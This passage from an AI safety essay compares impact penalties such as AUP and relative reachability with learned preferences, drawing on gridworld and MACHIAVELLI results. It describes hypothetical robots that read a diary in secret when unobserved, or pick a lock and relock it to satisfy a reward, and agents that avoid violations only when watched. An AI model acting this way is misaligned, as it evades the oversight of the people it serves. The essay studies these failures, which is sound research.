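| Poison reaction | 1 kg of poison | $10-\lambda$ |
| Oxygen reaction | 10 kg of oxygen | $10-10\lambda$ |
| Leave the plant idle | None | 0 |

With any positive $\lambda$, the AI prefers the poison to the oxygen. If $\lambda$ is above 10, it shuts the plant down. No value of $\lambda$ makes it choose the oxygen, because $\lambda$ multiplies both masses equally. The designers could give each kilogram of poison more than ten times the weight of a kilogram of oxygen, but they would have to know which waste is poisonous and that people don't want to be poisoned.

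A defender of relative reachability or AUP could reply that mass is an unusually crude measure. Poison in a river kills the fish, which hinders many goals, whereas oxygen drifts off. So a penalty on lost options might rank the two reactions correctly even if nobody had mentioned poison. This reply is fair for poisons, but it depends on the harm taking options away.

Lindner and colleagues divide the correct reward into a part about the task and a part about how the agent should treat its environment. They regard an impact penalty as a coarse approximation of the environmental part. This approximation works to the extent that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves, so that most large changes make it worse. But the penalty would also discourage improvements, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air if the plant found a free way to do it. AUP's designers could choose auxiliary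 rewards that reflect which changes people want, but Lindner and colleagues warn that the designers could get these rewards wrong too.

### Independent of values, safe and useful

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a more general argument when he discussed AUP with Turner. He thinks it is hard for an impact measure to be independent of human values, rule out every catastrophic plan, and still leave the AI able to do useful things.

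A penalty can easily meet two of the three requirements. Shah gives the example of a penalty of 1.01 on every action except doing nothing. If rewards never exceed 1, the agent never acts, so it is safe but useless. A penalty of zero leaves the agent useful but not safe. A penalty based on a complete account of human values could make the agent both safe and useful, but the designers would have to write that account, which is what they were trying to avoid.

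Shah said that he hadn't proved this, but a short argument nearly establishes it for ordinary prohibitions. Two houses could be physically identical, down to the diary in the bedside drawer. In one, the owner forbids the robot to read the diary. In the other, the owner would be happy for the robot to look up a recipe she once copied into it. If the robot's actions have the same effects in both houses, any penalty calculated from states, actions and effects is the same in both. A penalty high enough to stop the robot from reading the diary in the first house would therefore also stop it in the second, where reading is allowed.

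So no penalty of this kind can pick out exactly the forbidden acts in every house. Such a penalty could cover all of them by blocking the diary in both houses, but a householder could forbid almost anything, including dusting. A robot that avoided everything some householder might forbid would do almost nothing.

This standard is stricter than Shah's, because he asked only that the measure prevent catastrophes. Householders disagree much more about diaries than about burning the house down. A penalty that doesn't depend on values is therefore more likely to prevent catastrophes than to enforce house rules.

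Turner had two main replies. First, he distrusted claims about every possible impact measure. He thought similar pessimism had held the field back and that people easily confuse "it can't be done" with "I don't see how to do it". Second, he pointed to the approval incentive, which leads the agent to avoid acts that might get it switched off. This challenges the assumption that the two houses are identical. The first householder might switch the robot off for reading her diary and the second would not, so the penalties differ even though nobody gave the robot a list of values.

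Shah agreed that approval could capture a good deal of what people want, but thought it depended too much on the circumstances. He also argued that the more AUP relied on approval, the less independent of values it became. Turner answered that AUP still needed no separate input about values. Turner's position seems stronger to me for acts that people will notice, because predictions about a householder contain information about her rules. But if the robot reads the diary in secret, neither householder reacts, and the two houses are identical again.

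Turner later suggested, with low confidence, that designers might face a similar conflict and have to choose two of three things: large effects, no ready-made description of the world, and few or no assumptions about human values.

Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, came to agree with Shah. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she said that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of values. She gave Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. The spill matters only if the water is special in some way, and the robot needs to know something about people's preferences to tell whether it is.

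Krakovna thought designers could put those preferences in the description of the world or in the weights on the options the agent might lose. She acknowledged the objection that designers who have to learn preferences anyway might as well learn all of them and drop the impact measure. She wasn't certain how to answer it, but thought a separate low-impact term might make the reward easier for people to inspect.

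A contributor to the online discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* was most concerned about irrelevant detail. In the real world, a measure that ignores values would respond mostly to things like heat, air currents and the positions of air molecules. AUP with random rewards would mostly reward particular arrangements of air.

The household robot shows how this could happen. In the 22-state description, breaking the vase reduced what the robot could attain for a random reward by about 4%. If the description also includes 1,000 arrangements of the air, and the robot can produce and hold any of them, it has 22,000 states to choose from, or 11,000 with the vase broken. Either way it can find a state with a reward very close to 1, so breaking the vase reduces what it can attain by only about 0.005%. The contributor noted that an agent unable to perceive such details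 might avoid the problem.

### Adding past acts to the state

Designers might try recording the robot's acts permanently, as a formal repair that doesn't rely on values. A permanent record of who had read the diary made reading it irreversible. In the same way, a "has lied" flag that never turns off would make lying as irreversible as breaking the vase.

But a "has greeted" flag does the same for saying good morning. With both flags, the robot starts with four reachable records: neither act, a greeting only, a lie only, or both. Each act makes the two records without it unreachable, so relative reachability penalizes the two acts equally.

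The penalty for a lie also depends on which other flags are already on. After the robot has said good morning, a lie removes one of the two records still within reach, or 25% of the original four. If the robot has already done three harmless things that have their own flags, the penalty for a lie is only $1/2^4$, or about 6%. A second lie adds no penalty, because its flag is already on. Designers could replace the flag with a counter that runs from 0 to 10, but then the penalty for each lie would be 1/11, the same as for a unit of flour.

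To penalize lies more than greetings, the designers have to weight the records unequally. Let $w_{00}$ be the weight on the record with neither act, $w_{01}$ the weight on a greeting without a lie, $w_{10}$ the weight on a lie without a greeting, and $w_{11}$ the weight on both. If the penalty is the total weight of the records the robot can no longer reach, then

$$\text{penalty(lie)} = w_{00}+w_{01}, \qquad \text{penalty(greeting)} = w_{00}+w_{10}$$

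The lie has the larger penalty only if $w_{01}$ is greater than $w_{10}$.

| Where the designers put the weight | Penalty for greeting | Penalty for lying |
|---|---|---|
| Equally on all four records | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only on having greeted and never lied | 0 | 1 |
| Only on having lied and never greeted | 1 | 0 |

The last row might suit a householder who works nights, wants silence in the morning and asks the robot to tell callers that she is out. Flags and reachability give no reason to prefer one row over another, so the designers have to choose, which means writing down which act is forbidden.

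Recording only lies in the state, and not greetings, would also work, but this puts the same preference into the description instead of the weights. Krakovna named both approaches.

Designers who don't want to choose what to record could record everything. Suppose the robot has 20 possible actions at each step, including doing nothing, and the state contains the robot's whole history. Any first action other than doing nothing rules out the histories that begin with doing nothing, which are 1/20 of the total. Saying good morning, lying and humming therefore all receive the same 5% penalty. A complete record again produces something like Shah's 1.01, a fixed penalty for doing anything at all. Random auxiliary rewards for actions had the same weakness, except that they also added noise.

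### Learning what people want from how they left the room

If designers can't write the weights, the robot might be able to infer them. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that people have usually been living in a place before a robot arrives. An unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room is evidence that somebody has been careful not to knock it over.

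Their method assumes that a person, Alice, acted for a known number of steps and left the world in state $s_0$, which is all the robot sees. The robot considers different reward functions, described by numbers $\theta$, and asks how likely Alice would have been to leave the world this way under each:

$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\tau}p(\tau\mid\theta)$$

The sum covers every sequence of events $\tau$ that ends in $s_0$. In the model, Alice acts almost at random when her choices make little difference to her reward, and almost always chooses the best action when they make a large difference. The robot picks the $\theta$ that makes $s_0$ most likely and adds the resulting reward to the one its designers specified.

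The researchers compared this method with relative reachability in several gridworlds. In these results, the robot knew where Alice had started.

| World | Relative reachability | Inference from the state |
|---|---|---|
| A vase on the robot's shortest route | Avoids the vase | Avoids the vase |
| A toy train that breaks if stepped on | Avoids the train | Avoids the train |
| Apples to harvest, with no reward specified | Leaves the apples | Harvests them |
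| A train that needs a battery, which the specified reward omits | Lets the train stop | Replaces the battery |
| A vase that Alice had no reason to pass | Avoids the vase | Breaks the vase |

The battery world closely resembles the bread order. Nobody replaces used batteries, so relative reachability penalizes using one. The preference-inferring robot infers from the running train and the one battery left of two that Alice wanted the train to run more than she wanted to keep the battery. It learns to permit an irreversible act without being told to, which the penalties on lost options failed to do.

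The method does less well with the diary. Shah and colleagues point out that the robot learns little about whether Alice likes walking on carpets, because the room would look the same either way. The same is true of reading a diary and putting it back.

Suppose the robot begins with a 50% belief that people in the house object to breaking the vase, and the same belief about reading the diary. Someone has walked past the vase 20 times, and a person who didn't care would have had a 10% chance of breaking it each time. The vase would have survived all 20 passes by such a person with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, so finding it intact raises the robot's belief to 89%. The diary would be in its drawer whether or not anyone objected to reading it, so that belief stays at 50% however long the robot observes the drawer.

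People do sometimes leave evidence about privacy. If 30% of people who mind having their diary read put a lock on it, and only 3% of people who don't mind do so, finding a lock raises the robot's belief that the householder minds from 50% to 91%. But most people who mind would have no lock, and finding an unlocked diary lowers that belief to 42%. Even with a lock, a robot using a method that rewards only states might conclude that the householder wants her diary locked. It could then pick the lock, read the diary and lock it again, and still satisfy that preference.

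The vase that Alice never passed is a different kind of gap, which Shah and colleagues could close. When they had the robot assume that Alice might have started anywhere, it considered journeys on which she would have passed the vase, and learned to avoid breaking it. This doesn't help with the diary, because the drawer would be closed whatever had happened before.

The method also misses preferences that the world satisfies without human effort. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but the oxygen is there in spite of what they do, so the robot would not infer that they want it. And the researchers supplied the features that might matter, such as the number of broken vases, so the robot only had to learn how much each one mattered.

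### Power, harm and broken rules in text games

Arguments like these show that forbidden actions can leave options intact and that permitted ones can destroy them, but not how often this happens. Some evidence comes from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text-based games with more than 572,000 scenes. In each scene, the player reads a passage and chooses an action. Labels record whether each choice breaks an ethical rule, how much power it involves and whether it makes other characters worse off, which the benchmark calls disutility.

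The rules cover several acts that, like reading the diary, can leave options intact. Spying includes eavesdropping, trespassing means entering a place without permission, and deception includes white lies. Other rules forbid acts that usually remove options, such as killing and vandalism. "Power" in the benchmark means influence over the world, measured through physical effects, money, well-being and social influence. This differs from option loss, because a player who becomes rich gains power and may lose no options.

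Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, used ten of the games to test a way of steering agents after training. They first trained agents to score points. They then used separate classifiers to estimate whether each available choice involved, for example, deception, and to steer the agent towards or away from such choices.

Before any steering, the three kinds of label rose together. Compared with an agent that chose at random, the agents trained for points committed 62% more violations, scored 64% higher on power and caused 77% more disutility. A version also penalized for predicted harm during training was only about 6% above the random agent on all three.

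The individual rules are less uniform. Mujtaba and colleagues calculated rank correlations between the scores of their steered agents. Power was positively correlated with killing, physical harm, non-physical harm and stealing, but deception and spying were negatively correlated with killing, both kinds of harm and power. They suggest that the alternative to a serious wrong in the games is often a milder one, such as deceiving a guard instead of killing him.

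These correlations compare agents rather than individual choices, and they partly reflect how writers construct adventure stories. Still, they are a reason not to use one kind of wrong as a proxy for the others. In these games, steering an agent away from killing could make it lie more. A penalty on lost options might have a similar effect, because deceiving a guard leaves him with more options than killing him does.

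The evidence for steering is also weakest for spying and trespassing. The steered agents committed fewer of both, but across ten games the differences were not statistically significant. The classifier for spying caught 97% of real cases, but its scores imply that only about 8% of the choices it flagged involved spying, compared with about 45% for physical harm. When violations are rare, a larger share of flags are false alarms. An agent relying on such a classifier would avoid many innocent actions even though its designers had named the rule.

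### AUP's formula with ethical judgments

Overman and Bayati also used MACHIAVELLI, and their version of AUP shows what happens when designers put the values in directly. In the games, their system picks the action with the highest value of

$$U(s,a)-\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\right|$$

Here $U$ is how useful the main agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rates an action for winning the game. Each $q_i$ is a score from 0 to 10 that a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, assigns. The five overseers judge harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The default action $a_0$ is the available choice with the fewest violations.

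This would mean the household robot's penalty for lying was no longer zero. If the honesty overseer scored the truth about the oven 9 and the lie 2, the difference would be 7, even though both answers left the oven, the flour and the vase unchanged.

The designers choose a target rate of avoidable violations, $\alpha$, and the system adjusts $\lambda$ after each step:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+0.1(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

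The loss $\ell_t$ counts violations beyond the fewest the player could have committed in that scene. With a target of 10%, one avoidable violation raises $\lambda$ by 0.09 and a step without one lowers it by 0.01, so nine such steps offset the increase. The table gives the results for two games, each played ten times for 100 steps.

| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
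|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the loosest target cut violations by about two fifths without reducing the reward. In *Pendragon Rising*, it cut them by more but also reduced the reward by about a fifth. So AUP's formula can enforce rules about lying and spying reasonably well when its inputs contain judgments about those acts.

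That isn't evidence that low impact tracks prohibitions, because the system received the prohibitions in three places. The overseers judged ethical qualities, the default action was the one with the fewest violations, and another set of calls to Sonnet 4.5 used the benchmark's list of rules to count violations. The formula now measures whether anyone can undo an action only to the extent that an overseer considers it.

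The absolute value is also harder to justify with these inputs. If the default action scores 6 for honesty, an action that scores 9 gets the same penalty as one that scores 3, even though designers rarely need to discourage extra honesty. This matters less when the default is the least objectionable action, because few alternatives are likely to score much higher.

### A test that separates the two

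MACHIAVELLI has no label for whether a player can undo a choice, so neither study could compare forbidden acts that leave options intact with those that remove them. Zhao and colleagues came closer by varying whether an agent could restore a cancelled booking and whether the request was clear, but an unclear request is not a prohibition.

A more direct test could use 400 boxes, each holding something useful for the robot's task. Half have lids that can be closed again, and half have seals that break permanently. Each kind is half blue and half green. At the start of each run, the researchers randomly choose which color the householder has forbidden, without telling the robot. Color has no effect on what the robot can do, so the forbidden and permitted boxes differ only in the rule.

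The table shows how many boxes two idealized agents would open. One opens a box only if it can close it again, and the other has been told the rule.

| Boxes, 100 of each | Agent that keeps options open | Agent that knows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted, lid closes again | 100 | 100 |
| Permitted, seal breaks | 0 | 100 |
| Forbidden, lid closes again | 100 | 0 |
| Forbidden, seal breaks | 0 | 0 |

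The agent that keeps options open breaks the rule 100 times. An agent that opened 200 boxes at random would also break it 100 times on average. In this test, keeping options open prevents violations only because the agent opens fewer boxes.

Researchers could then vary how much the two properties overlap. If 95 of every 100 forbidden boxes had seals that broke, the agent that keeps options open would obey the rule 95% of the time and appear to understand it. The vase worlds are an extreme case, in which every forbidden act removes options. Designers would need to estimate what share of the acts people forbid in a real house or office remove options, weighting each act by how much it matters, to know how much protection an impact penalty gives there.

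Researchers could also use the same boxes to test where an agent gets its information about the rule. They could start by giving the agent no clues, then add a householder who switches it off when she sees it open a forbidden box, then leave signs of how she has treated the boxes in the past, and finally state the rule. If violations fell only when she was watching, the agent would have learned to avoid being caught, but if they also fell when she was away, it would have learned something about which boxes she wanted left closed.
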